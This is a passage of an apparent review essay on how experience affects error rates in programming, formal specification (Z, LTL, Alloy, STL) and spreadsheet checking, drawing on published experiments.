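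The individual programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. However, on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the published failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About one failure in five occurred on an input where at least one other program also failed.

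Independent work still helped. The published counts imply that if a system used three of the 27 programs, picked at random, at least two would fail together on about 37 inputs in a million. That is about one-nineteenth of the average single program's failure rate, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. The benefit also depends on a correct specification. All the programmers worked from the same document, so a mistake in it could have affected every version, and a majority vote would not have corrected it.

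Fourteen of the programmers were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Most had less than a year of programming experience outside their studies, but two had more than five years. Knight and Leveson did not link these details to individual programs, to protect the students' identities, so the experiment can't show whether background predicted failures. They did report that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, contained several faults that also appeared in other programs.

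About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Programs written at the two universities shared failures, so having the same teachers does not fully explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer overlooked one of these cases.

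Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. Of the 26 programmers who answered their questionnaire, 22 rated their knowledge of Pascal, the language they used, as thorough or expert. More practice with Pascal would probably not have prevented these faults, but a specialist in numerical methods might have avoided the error with cosines. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

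### Which experience counts, and for how long

Experience reduces errors most clearly in the early stages of learning to program. In a 1983 experiment by Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich, summarised by Dieste and colleagues, students were given a problem that required a loop, a set of instructions that a program repeats. Accuracy was 19% for students in their first programming course, 49% for those in a second course and 83% for those in advanced courses. First-course students were therefore wrong almost five times as often as advanced students (81% against 17%). The advanced students may have been more capable to begin with, since weaker students tend to drop out, but the gap is much larger than any in these experiments between professionals with different numbers of years at work.

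Other studies reviewed by Feitelson and by Shrikanth et al. also suggest that the benefit of experience levels off. Bergersen et al. found that the first few years of experience correlated with developers' performance. Sonnentag found no relation between years of experience and performance among professionals, but cited evidence that experience matters for students. These findings and the comparison of developers above and below three years of experience make it likely that most of the gain from general programming practice comes during training and the first few years of work. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not establish exactly when improvement stops.

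Sackman and colleagues suggested in 1968 that a general programming skill explains many of the early differences between people, and that it later divides into separate skills that depend on what each person has specialised in. A programmer with ten years of experience could then be excellent at one kind of work and ordinary at another, which might explain why years of experience stop predicting performance. The results on test-driven development and on familiarity with tools fit this idea, although Sackman's evidence was weak. Scores on a written test of programming knowledge correlated with the trainees' course grades, but did not consistently predict how either group performed in the experiments.

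Academic training and familiarity with the tools and method in use are better supported as predictors of code quality than years in industry. Studies disagree on whether self-ratings predict performance. Siegmund and colleagues found that performance in understanding programs had a correlation of 0.54 with self-rated experience and 0.36 with years of programming. Aranda and colleagues, however, found practically no relation between self-ratings and effectiveness. A direct test of skill avoids relying on self-ratings, but the one Bergersen and colleagues developed, with 12 programming tasks in Java, takes several hours.

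None of these experiments followed the same programmers over many years. Some of the best programmers may move into management or design and write less code, so that those left with the most experience are less capable on average. The average error rate could then stay flat even if each programmer kept improving.

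## Experiments on writing and reading formal specifications

The programming experiments suggest that the first years of practice reduce errors most, and experiments on formal specifications fit this pattern. Some of the gaps between newcomers to a specification language and more experienced users are larger than any between professional programmers with different years of experience. The experienced users still get many answers wrong, even on single formulas.

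### Drawing conclusions from a specification

In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested whether training in a formal notation protects people from everyday errors of reasoning. The notation was Z, a specification language based on set theory and logic. The 120 participants in their four experiments all had some knowledge of Z and some training in logical deduction. They were 72 academic staff, 26 students and 22 computing professionals, and they averaged 4.6 years of experience with Z. Of these, 31 rated themselves as novices, 54 as proficient and 35 as experts.

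The experiment on "if … then" had 40 participants, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions without time pressure. Half saw realistic specifications, such as a library database, and the other half saw the same logic applied to colours and shapes. One realistic question used this rule from a program that monitors a nuclear reactor: if the cooler temperature is above the maximum, the reactor status is not "OK". A rule of this form allows four kinds of question.

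| Known fact | What follows | Name of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature is above the maximum | Status is not OK | Modus ponens |
| Status is OK | Temperature is not above the maximum | Modus tollens |
| Temperature is not above the maximum | Nothing | Denial of the antecedent (a fallacy) |
| Status is not OK | Nothing | Affirmation of the consequent (a fallacy) |

Nothing follows in the last two cases because the status might not be OK for a different reason. Participants got 98% of the modus ponens questions right but only 83% of the modus tollens questions. Trained users also committed both fallacies, although Vinter and colleagues give conflicting figures for which was more common.

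The share of correct answers rose with experience, with a correlation of 0.41 for years of using Z and 0.45 for self-rated expertise. Both correlations are well above the 0.15 that Peitek and colleagues found between years of programming and scores for reading Java, but they account for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

### How much an expert gains in the Z model

To separate the effect of expertise from the effects of the question, Vinter and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that estimated the probability of a correct answer from the person's expertise, the type of inference and whether the material was realistic. Expertise improved the model's fit more than either of the other factors.

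Their worked example is a specification for a guided missile. It contains the rule

`current ≠ target ⇒ report = Miss`

where the arrow again means "if … then". The only possible reports are "Hit" and "Miss". If the report is "Hit", the missile's current position must be the target, which is a modus tollens inference. The model first computes a score *z*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). For an expert reading realistic material, the score is a constant, plus an amount for modus tollens, minus an adjustment for the average effects of the three factors:

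*z* = 2.4588 + 0.7010 − 0.0809 = 3.0789

The probability of a correct answer is then *e*ᶻ / (1 + *e*ᶻ), or 95.6%. The model subtracts 1.7765 from the score for a novice and 0.0207 for a proficient user.

| Expertise | Score *z* | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1.3024 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Proficient | 3.0582 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Expert | 3.0789 | 95.6% | 4.4% |

The error ratio between novices and experts is 4.9, more than twice the ratio in the wall task. Nearly all of the improvement comes between the novice and proficient levels. This resembles the results for developers with more and less than three years of experience, but the evidence for a plateau in Z is weaker, because the proficient users' odds of being wrong could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5 times the experts' odds.

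The way the author writes the rule matters as much as who reads it. The same requirement can take a more direct form:

`report = Hit ⇒ current = target`

A reader who knows that the report is "Hit" now needs only modus ponens. The model predicts that a novice will be wrong 2.9% of the time and an expert 0.5%. A novice reading the direct version is therefore predicted to make fewer errors than an expert reading the original. Abstract material, with single letters in place of meaningful names, raises the predicted error rate on the original rule from 21% to 40% for a novice and from 4% to 10% for an expert.

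These percentages are estimates from a simple formula that assumes expertise changes the odds by the same factor in every kind of question. The model classified 88% of the answers correctly, but about 85% of all answers were right, so always predicting a right answer would have done nearly as well. The benefit of realistic names may not carry over to other kinds of logic, since the group with abstract material did better on many tasks in the other experiments.

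The errors followed patterns that psychologists already knew from experiments in ordinary language. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) reports the same for statements with "all" and "some". In a small pilot study, experienced software engineers all made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Colleagues who make the same error are unlikely to notice it in each other's work. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

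Real specifications also combine conditions, which the model does not cover. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 83% of questions about a single "if … then", but only 66% when one was nested inside another and 63% on operations whose conditions left some situations uncovered. The study had no expert group, so it is unclear how much of this difficulty would disappear with practice.

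### From English into temporal logic

Participants in the Z experiments reasoned about specifications written by others. Writing a specification seems to be harder. In the LTL survey by Greenman and colleagues, the error rates for translating English into LTL were 47% for students and 28% for researchers. The rates for translating LTL into English were 23% and 15%.

The 57 students were taking an applied logic course and had attended four lectures on LTL and completed a lab and two assignments. Of the 29 researchers, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods or verification. Greenman and colleagues gave each researcher only two writing questions to save their time, so the 28% error rate is about 16 wrong answers out of 58. Even if the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 18% to 40%. A year later, 11 students from the same course answered similar questions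 while explaining their reasoning aloud. Their error rates were almost the same as the earlier students', at 47% for writing and 24% for reading.

One of the writing questions asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on at exactly one moment, but not necessarily the first. Some people answered

`F(red and X(G(not red)))`

This means that at some moment the light is on, and from the next moment it stays off for ever. That sounds right, but consider a run in which the light is on, then off, then on again, and then off for good. The second time the light comes on satisfies the formula, which places no restriction on what happened earlier. A correct version also requires the light to stay off until the moment in question:

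`(not red) U (red and X(G(not red)))`

Four of the researchers' answers had an error that seems to come from reading "eventually" as "the first time this happens". Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

A typical reading error involves the formula

`red → X(X(X red))`

The formula means that if the light is on at the first moment, it is on again three moments later. Several people translated it as a rule about every moment at which the light is on, which would need an "always" in front. Four researchers made this mistake. The most common writing error is the reverse, leaving out an "always" that is needed. In both cases, people seem to assume that a rule applies at all times, whether or not the formula specifies this.

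Even specialists in these misconceptions can make mistakes. Greenman and colleagues list `G(red) U (not red)` as a common student error and describe it as impossible to satisfy. But by their own definition of "until", it is true of any run in which the light is off at the first moment, because the second condition then holds immediately and the first never has to hold.

The researchers mostly understood the individual operators. In a third kind of question, people had to decide whether a particular run satisfied a given formula. Greenman and colleagues identified a misconception in 64 of the students' 513 answers (12%) but only 4 of the researchers' 116 (3%). This comparison somewhat favors the researchers, because they saw the runs as pictures, while the students saw them in a text notation that confused some of them. But the same researchers got more than a quarter of the writing questions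 wrong. Someone who can check a formula against a given run may still write a flawed formula because they don't think of the run that would expose the flaw.

### Questions that people tend to get wrong

To find misconceptions, Greenman and colleagues had 90 students write and answer questions in a first round, then kept the questions that had produced the most misconceptions. The error rates they found are therefore probably higher than for a random sample of everyday requirements. Selecting questions this way could also exaggerate the benefit of experience, since a test designed around learners' misconceptions may miss errors more typical of researchers.

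Greenman and colleagues clarified the wording of some questions between the students' test and the researchers' test. In 18 of the students' answers, the formula was correct for a reasonable but unintended reading of the English. For example, "blue will turn on" could mean that the light is on at some point or that it switches from off to on. Only one of the researchers' answers had this problem. Counting all these answers as correct would lower the error rates to about 41% for students and 26% for researchers, and the error ratio from 1.7 to 1.6, so the ambiguity accounts for little of the gap. None of the answers from a later group of 11 students had this problem, and 47% were still wrong.

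Participants also had no tool to show them which runs their formula allowed. Such a tool would probably have helped with the red light, but it would not catch every error. Checking a system against a formula does not reveal a mistake that both contain.

### Researchers and well-prepared students

A later survey casts some doubt on whether researchers make fewer errors. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues studied a version of LTL for runs that end, such as those of a program that terminates. This small change can affect what a formula means. For instance, "next" may have no next moment to refer to.

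They tested 24 people through a research symposium on this logic, which had attracted leading specialists. They also tested two classes of students at a British university, who had attended a lecture on each version of the logic and had already completed a test on ordinary LTL as homework. Students on an embedded systems course at an American university took tests on ordinary LTL only, first after reading a textbook and then after a lecture.

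| Group | Logic | Formulas written wrongly | Formulas described wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium researchers | Both versions | 34% | 20% |
| British students, 2023 | Both versions | 21% | 16% |
| British students, 2024 | Both versions | 25% | 16% |
| American students, before the lecture | Ordinary LTL | 66% | 48% |
| American students, after the lecture | Ordinary LTL | 63% | 39% |

The researchers did worse than the British students, but Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing percentages between groups. The researchers first had 15 minutes during a conference to answer a random selection of the questions, whereas the students did theirs as homework. Ten researchers finished in that time and the others finished later, but some may still have rushed. Only 11 of the 24 researchers said they knew the finite version well. The American students' second test was also harder than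 their first, which may hide some improvement.

The British students were unusually well prepared, and the 2023 class had answered 92% of the earlier LTL test correctly. Their results are at least a reason not to assume that a research career helps more than recent, specific practice. Similarly, in the programming experiments, familiarity with the tools and method in use predicted code quality better than years in industry did. The error with the light that is on "exactly once" recurred among both the researchers and the British students. Those who made it usually did so in both versions of the logic, which suggests a misunderstanding rather than a slip.

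Practice questions can help to distinguish misconceptions from slips. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. One wrong choice could come from a misread question or a stray click, but a repeated pattern suggests that the learner has the wrong idea. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. A misunderstanding about "always" was again the most common, and matched 29% of the wrong answers. The tutor sets more questions on whatever a learner finds difficult, so the 23% does not measure ordinary skill.

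### Choosing a formula without writing one

If the difficulty lies mainly in the notation, a tool might reduce it for people without years of practice. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents PICK, a program for people who ask a language model to write formulas for them. The model turns an English description into several candidate formulas. PICK finds concrete runs that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the user accepts or rejects each run. By default, PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it, and the last one left needs at least one vote in its favour.

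For the red light, one such run would be on, off, on and then off for ever. Someone who wants the light on exactly once can reject it without knowing what "until" means in LTL. In the experiments by Prasad and colleagues, novices using PICK matched participants with training in LTL. In a talk on the same research, *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report that participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL judged a median of eight runs when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine.

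PICK relies less on users' experience with the notation and more on their knowledge of what the system should do, which a domain expert is more likely to have. It cannot supply a correct formula if none of the candidates is correct, although it may reveal the problem when the user has rejected them all. The method also requires runs that are short enough to judge. Validating a complete specification may be much harder, and researchers have tested that task separately with signal temporal logic (STL).

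### Repairing and building models in Alloy

Alloy is a specification language that describes a system in terms of sets and the relations between them. Its companion tool, the Alloy Analyzer, can display examples that fit a specification and search for counterexamples to a claim about it. In *An Empirical Study Assessing Software Modeling in Alloy*, Mansoor, Bagheri and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people three short models with ten planted bugs and an English description of what each model should do. Participants received one point for correcting a bug and half a point for finding it without correcting it.

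One of the models described a balanced search tree, a way of storing data in which no branch can be much deeper than another. The correct rule required a difference in depth to be at least −1 *and* at most 1. Mansoor and colleagues changed "and" to "or". Every number is either at least −1 or at most 1, so the altered rule allowed any difference in depth.

The 17 novices scored 5.6 out of 10 on average, and the 13 non-novices scored 8.6. The novices lost about 44% of the points and the non-novices 14%, a ratio of 3.2. The benefit of experience depended on the type of bug. Three of the ten bugs were syntax errors, which break the grammar of the language, and the other seven changed the meaning of the model.

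| Type of bug | Points lost by novices | Points lost by non-novices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax (3 bugs) | 21% | 3% | 8.0 |
| Meaning (7 bugs) | 54% | 19% | 2.9 |

Experience almost eliminated trouble with syntax, where the Analyzer's error messages also help, but non-novices still lost nearly a fifth of the points for bugs that changed the meaning. Programming students show a similar pattern as they learn. *From Bugs to Breakthroughs* (Just, Schantong and Siegmund, 2025) classified 710 errors that students made during a second programming course. Syntax and semantic errors almost disappeared over the course, but logical errors persisted.

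The way Mansoor and colleagues formed the groups may have widened the gap. Non-novices either had more than a year of experience with Alloy, or were familiar with it and rated their understanding of its syntax at 3 or more out of 5. Participants gave these ratings after completing the tasks, so someone with a few months' experience who had just struggled might have given a low rating and been classed as a novice. Greenman and colleagues avoided asking for ratings at the end of their LTL survey for this reason. Some non-novices may also have seen the original models before. But a few people dropped out because they did not understand Alloy, and including them would probably have made the novices' results worse.

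Mansoor and colleagues also asked 16 of the participants, eight from each group, to complete a partial model of a linked list, in which each item points to the next. They had to write rules for inserting and removing an item, state general properties such as the absence of loops, and add checks for them. This was much harder than repairing a model. Only two of the eight non-novices and none of the novices wrote the insertion rule correctly. Three non-novices got the removal rule right.

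A common mistake in the insertion rule was failing to say that the lists before and after the insertion must differ. A programmer may take this for granted, because an insert command changes the list. An Alloy rule instead describes a relation between two lists, and the Analyzer allows any pair that the rule doesn't exclude. The author must therefore state what changes and that everything else stays the same.

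Using the tool did not necessarily help. Two participants, one from each group, ran their insertion rule and saw an incorrect example, but neither corrected the rule. Across all eight parts of the task, non-novices lost about 34% of the available points, compared with 74% for novices, but nobody in either group got every part right.

### Large gains and high remaining rates

The error ratios vary widely, and a high ratio does not always go with a low remaining error rate.

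| Task | Less experienced | More experienced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens in realistic Z (model estimate) | 21% | 4% | 4.9 |
| Fixing Alloy bugs (points lost) | 44% | 14% | 3.2 |
| Writing LTL | 47% | 28% | 1.7 |
| Reading LTL | 23% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Writing the Alloy insertion rule | 100% | 75% | 1.3 |

The two largest ratios come from tasks in which people worked on an existing specification. Writing from an English description produced smaller ratios and the highest remaining error rates. The figure for the insertion rule comes from only eight people in each group, so the non-novices' true rate could be from about 41% to 93%. The researchers' rate for LTL is better established. If it applied to ordinary requirements, even a specification with ten formulas would almost certainly contain an error.

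In spreadsheets, the best estimate of the error ratio for experienced students was 2, and the gap was about one percentage point per cell. Experience seems to help more in formal specifications, where the gaps are 8 to 30 points. Part of this difference comes from what the researchers counted. An LTL answer is wrong if any part of the formula is wrong, whereas a cell is only a small part of a spreadsheet. If each formula had five places where an independent error could occur, error rates of 47% and 28% per formula would correspond to about 12% and 6% per place, a ratio of 1.9. That is close to the spreadsheet ratio, although the rates themselves are still several times higher. Counting whole spreadsheets in the wall task gives error rates of 35% and 24%, a ratio of 1.5, which is close to the 1.7 for whole LTL formulas.

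The choice of novices probably explains some of the rest. Almost any business student has used a spreadsheet, but some of the Alloy novices had only recently started learning the language. The Alloy comparison therefore covers the period when people learn fastest, as does the comparison between first-course and advanced programming students. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that even a few months with Alloy can make a big difference.

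The tasks also required different skills. About half of the errors in the wall task came from overlooking a number in the instructions, which experience with spreadsheets does little to prevent. The questions about LTL and Z tested whether people understood particular logical constructions, and training can correct such misunderstandings. Experience should therefore look more useful in the LTL and Z experiments than in writing a long specification, where the writer must also remember every requirement and exception.

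As in the spreadsheet and programming experiments, differences in talent may explain part of the gap. The ratios are therefore probably more useful for helping an employer choose between people than for predicting how much someone would gain from more practice.

All of these rates describe answers submitted after a short exercise, whereas experts at work revise their specifications. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of specialists writing machine-checked proofs, cites a month-long study of people using the proof assistant Coq, in which more than 75% of proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications. Some of those changes may only have made a proof easier, so the figure is not an error rate. It does suggest that experts rely on repeated correction as well as on getting the first draft right. Repeated correction works best for errors that block a proof, and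 a formula that is too permissive may never block one.

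## Experiments on finding errors in finished work

The usual remedy for errors is to have someone check the work. According to Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, software companies typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, which reduces the share of faulty lines from 2–5% to 0.1–0.2%. Spreadsheets in daily use contain almost as many errors as new ones, apparently because few people test them thoroughly.

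The experiments give some support to the idea that a company could let anyone write the first version and save its experts for checking, which would make sense if experienced people were much better at finding errors. But in the spreadsheet experiments, experienced checkers still missed between about a quarter and two-thirds of the errors, and checking formal specifications seems to be even harder.

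### Accountants and spreadsheet experts

*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) tested how well 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students could find planted errors in six small spreadsheets, each containing up to two. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but participants found only about 55% of them on average, and Panko notes that nobody found them all.

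The planted errors were of two types. Domain errors were in formulas that required knowledge of accounting, and device errors came from using the computer, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. Accountants found more of the domain errors but did not work faster. Spreadsheet experts found no more device errors or formula errors than novices did, though they worked faster. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the shortest time.

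After opponents in legal disputes found errors in its models, the US Army Corps of Engineers began requiring inspections by teams that include both subject specialists and software or spreadsheet professionals. Aurigemma and Panko report that such an inspection takes a few hundred hours.

The accountants in the experiment may have been less expert than their job title suggests, since *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes them as still working on their accreditation. The experiment was also too small to show that spreadsheet expertise makes no difference. If half of the errors were in formulas and half of the participants counted as spreadsheet experts, each person had at most six formula errors to find. The experts would then have needed an advantage of about 15 percentage points for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, so an advantage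 of 5 or 10 points could easily have gone undetected.

A second experiment by Galletta and others suggests why knowledge of formulas might help so little. In it, 113 MBA students found about half of the planted errors. Those who worked from printed copies found more than those who worked on screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas found no more errors than students who saw only the numbers. If people find errors mainly by noticing an implausible number, knowing what the number should be helps more than knowing how spreadsheets work.

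### Professionals and students

Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, reached a more favourable conclusion about experience. Their participants were 34 second-year accounting and finance students and 13 professionals: eight accountants, two financial analysts, two software developers and one actuary. Participants had to find and correct 42 errors planted in a spreadsheet that covered a company's payroll, its office expenses and a five-year projection.

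| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by students | Corrected by professionals | Ratio of shares left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 63% | 79% | 1.8 |
| Data entry | 8 | 63% | 68% | 1.2 |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 65% | 85% | 2.3 |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 11% | 17% | 1.1 |
| All | 42 | 58% | 72% | 1.5 |

Bishop and McDaid describe the professionals' advantage on formula errors as 16% to 25%, by which they mean percentage points. The 16-point figure comes from comparing the professionals with the 34 students, and the 25-point figure from comparing them with 228 students in an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin. Those students found 54% of the formula errors in an almost identical spreadsheet. The 16-point figure is safer because both groups had the same spreadsheet and instructions. Howe and Simkin's students found 72% of the data entry errors,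 slightly more than the 68% the professionals corrected, so the comparison between experiments does not always favour experience.

The professionals left 21% of the formula errors uncorrected and the students left 37%, a ratio of 1.8. This is close to several ratios from experiments on building spreadsheets and writing specifications. The professionals were also faster. They had no time limit, but finished in 28 minutes on average, compared with 36 for the students.

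Bishop and McDaid suggest that Galletta and colleagues found no such advantage because that study relied on participants' own reports of their spreadsheet expertise. A study can miss a real difference when participants misjudge their expertise, as with the students' estimates of their hours of spreadsheet practice. Bishop and McDaid instead recruited people they knew had a good working knowledge of spreadsheets.

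Their method also has a weakness, because their two groups differed in more than spreadsheet experience. They argue that the task needed little knowledge of accounting, which the students were studying anyway, but practising accountants know more about payrolls and budgets than second-year students do and are probably more used to looking for mistakes in them. Galletta and colleagues at least tried to separate spreadsheet expertise from accounting expertise. The two results may also be compatible, since 16 points is close to the smallest advantage that the earlier experiment could reliably detect.

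The professionals' advantage was uneven. One formula was supposed to give a warning if expenses exceeded 70,000, but its limit was 7,000, even though a note on the spreadsheet stated the correct figure. 38% of the professionals corrected the formula, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at it exactly twice, and none of them corrected it the second time. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the logic so easily that they did not examine the number. With only 13 professionals, the students' better result could also be due to chance.

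The other formula contained two errors. It took a figure from the wrong cell of another worksheet and multiplied it by four to turn a quarterly amount into a yearly one, although the amount in the correct cell was already yearly. The professionals did better here, and 38% of them corrected the formula, compared with 12% of the students. Another 46% of the professionals noticed that something was wrong but repaired it incorrectly. Most of them corrected the cell reference but kept the multiplication. They seem to have assumed that the first error they found was the only one.

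### Easy and difficult errors

The type of error can matter more than who is looking for it. In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people who had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years searched for 15 planted errors and found only 37% of them. Bishop and McDaid's students corrected 58% of the errors in their experiment, but they weren't necessarily better checkers, because the spreadsheets and errors were different.

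Anderson's participants were best at finding errors such as a missing variable (58%) or a sum over the wrong range of cells (57%). Only 15% noticed a number that the spreadsheet had stored as text, and between 2% and 8% noticed problems with dates or with less common functions. Automatic checking tools found fewer errors on average (27%), but they found 82% of the numbers stored as text and only 18% of the missing variables. The experiment shows that people with years of practice still miss many errors, but it had no group of novices, so it can't show how much the practice helped.

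Planted errors may give a misleading picture of expertise. Aurigemma and Panko explain that researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to define, and that Anderson's spreadsheet had few errors that required knowledge of the subject and few missing steps. Domain experts may have the greatest advantage in finding errors of these two kinds. Aurigemma and Panko therefore gave students spreadsheets that other students had built, containing the errors the builders had made. The inspectors did about as well as people in experiments with planted errors, but two automatic tools were almost useless. Because all the inspectors were students, the effect of experience on finding real errors remains uncertain.

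Other experiments have given conflicting results about which people are better at finding errors. Powell and colleagues report that Howe and Simkin found no characteristic that significantly predicted how many errors of each type their students would find. In Purser and Chadwick's web survey of professionals and students, experienced users found a much higher percentage of errors than novices. Purser and Chadwick then explained the types of spreadsheet error to the participants. This helped them notice risky design, but they found fewer of the errors that made the numbers wrong. Perhaps they paid less attention to the numbers once they had more kinds of problem to look for.

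Practice at checking may help more than general experience with spreadsheets. In experiments by Teo and Lee-Partridge, people got better at finding errors as they practised, especially logic errors and omissions. They improved less at finding typing errors and duplicated inputs. A person can build spreadsheets for ten years without much practice at finding errors, particularly if nobody points out the ones that remain.

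Thoroughness probably matters too. Bishop and McDaid recorded every cell that participants selected, and found that the number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. Part of this relationship comes from the method, which counted a cell as inspected whenever a participant changed it, including to correct an error. Still, even an experienced checker is likely to miss an error in a cell they don't look at.

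### One expert or three novices

Bishop and McDaid also calculated what would happen if students worked separately and then pooled their corrections. They formed every possible group of three and counted the errors that at least one member had corrected. The average was 81%, compared with 72% for a single professional. In an earlier experiment by Panko, real groups of three found 83% of the errors. Their members first inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met to discuss it, but the meetings only pooled the errors they had already found.

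If the students had missed errors independently, three of them together would have corrected about 93% of the errors (1 − 0.42³). The actual figure was lower, so they tended to miss the same errors. Three students also needed about 108 minutes of work in total, nearly four times as long as one professional.

If an author makes errors in 4% of the elements of the earlier 50-element specification, a checker as good as an average student in this experiment would reduce the error rate to about 1.7%, leaving a chance of about 57% that at least one error remains. A professional would reduce these figures to about 1.1% and 43%, and three students to about 0.8% and 32%. The chances assume that errors are independent. The professional's advantage is useful, but an organisation that can either add two more checkers or replace a novice with a professional would do better to add the checkers.

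Authors are poor checkers of their own work. After the wall task, Panko gave students 20 minutes of instruction in debugging and returned their spreadsheets for them to check. Of the 19 participants who had made errors, only three (16%) corrected them. Panko suspects that the thinking that leads to an error also keeps the author from seeing it. The comparison with checking other people's spreadsheets is not quite fair, because authors have already corrected the errors they find easy to see, but it does suggest that even an expert author needs someone else to read the work.

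### Checking programs

Code inspection became a team activity because individual programmers miss so many errors. Panko reports that single inspectors find 20% to 40% of errors, while Aurigemma and Panko report an average of 40% to 60% for software engineers. In the method Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976, several people read the code separately before meeting. They cover no more than about 100 statements in a session and limit both preparation and meeting to about two hours, because longer sessions find a smaller share of the errors. They must also know the code and its purpose very well before they start. One round usually finds 60% to 80% of the errors, so companies repeat the process at several stages.

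This method gives everyone specific knowledge that years of general experience may not provide. Experience seems to help people recognise errors in short programs and specifications, as in the experiments by Wiedenbeck and by Mansoor and colleagues. But reviewers of a large program also have to work out what its author intended, and an experienced programmer new to the project starts without that knowledge.

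### Does this specification guarantee a win?

Formal specifications are harder to check in a further way, because a specification allows many behaviours and a single harmful one makes it unsafe, whereas a spreadsheet checker can look at one set of numbers. The experiments on this task use signal temporal logic (STL), in which `F[0,20] x` means that x holds at some step from 0 to 20, and `G[0,20] x` means that x holds at every step from 0 to 20.

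Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can validate such specifications. They recruited 62 people, some from a general pool of volunteers and some from research groups in formal methods. Participants saw a small grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red opponents who never moved. To win, a blue player had to reach the flag and bring it home without being caught. Participants also saw a specification that restricted the blue team's movements, and had to choose one of three answers:

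- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants did not know this proportion, so they could not have chosen that strategy deliberately, but the comparison shows that their judgements were unreliable.

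Participants who said they were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.279. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true correlation could be negligible or about as strong as the one between experience and accuracy in Z. Siu and colleagues had lowered some participants' familiarity ratings when their explanations showed that they did not know what formal methods were, such as when they counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

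Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so the symbols themselves were not the main obstacle. Someone who can read every line of a specification may still be unable to work out everything it permits.

### The bias towards "valid"

Participants tended to accept specifications whether or not they were safe. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. The second tendency was stronger.

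A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the blue player starts at home and that the specification is

`F[0,20] flag and F[0,30] home`

The specification requires the player to be at the flag at some step up to 20 and at home at some step up to 30. A player who takes the flag and never comes back satisfies it, because the player was already at home at step 0. A winning plan, in which the player takes the flag and returns by step 30, also satisfies it and is easy to imagine. Someone who stops after finding that plan will call the specification valid.

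Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants did stop in this way, looking for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allows. They also cite psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information. They found a similar tendency when they reanalysed the LTL experiments by Greenman and colleagues. In one group of students, correct answers clearly outnumbered incorrect ones when a run satisfied the formula, but not when the run violated it.

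Familiarity with formal methods did not clearly reduce the bias. The 13 participants who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 did not differ significantly from the other 49 in how often they gave each of the three answers. People who write temporal logic specifications often make them too permissive. If checkers also tend to overlook the harmful behaviours that a specification permits, the errors that writers make most often are among those that inspection is least likely to catch.

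The familiar participants were also very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The 49 unfamiliar participants were slightly more confident when they were right. Siu and colleagues conclude that the familiar group was equally confident whether right or wrong, but the evidence that the two groups differed in this is weak. The difference among the unfamiliar participants was only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and one that small would probably not have reached significance in the familiar group of 13. A reader's confidence in either group would not have been a useful guide to whether the answer was right.

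### A second experiment with STL

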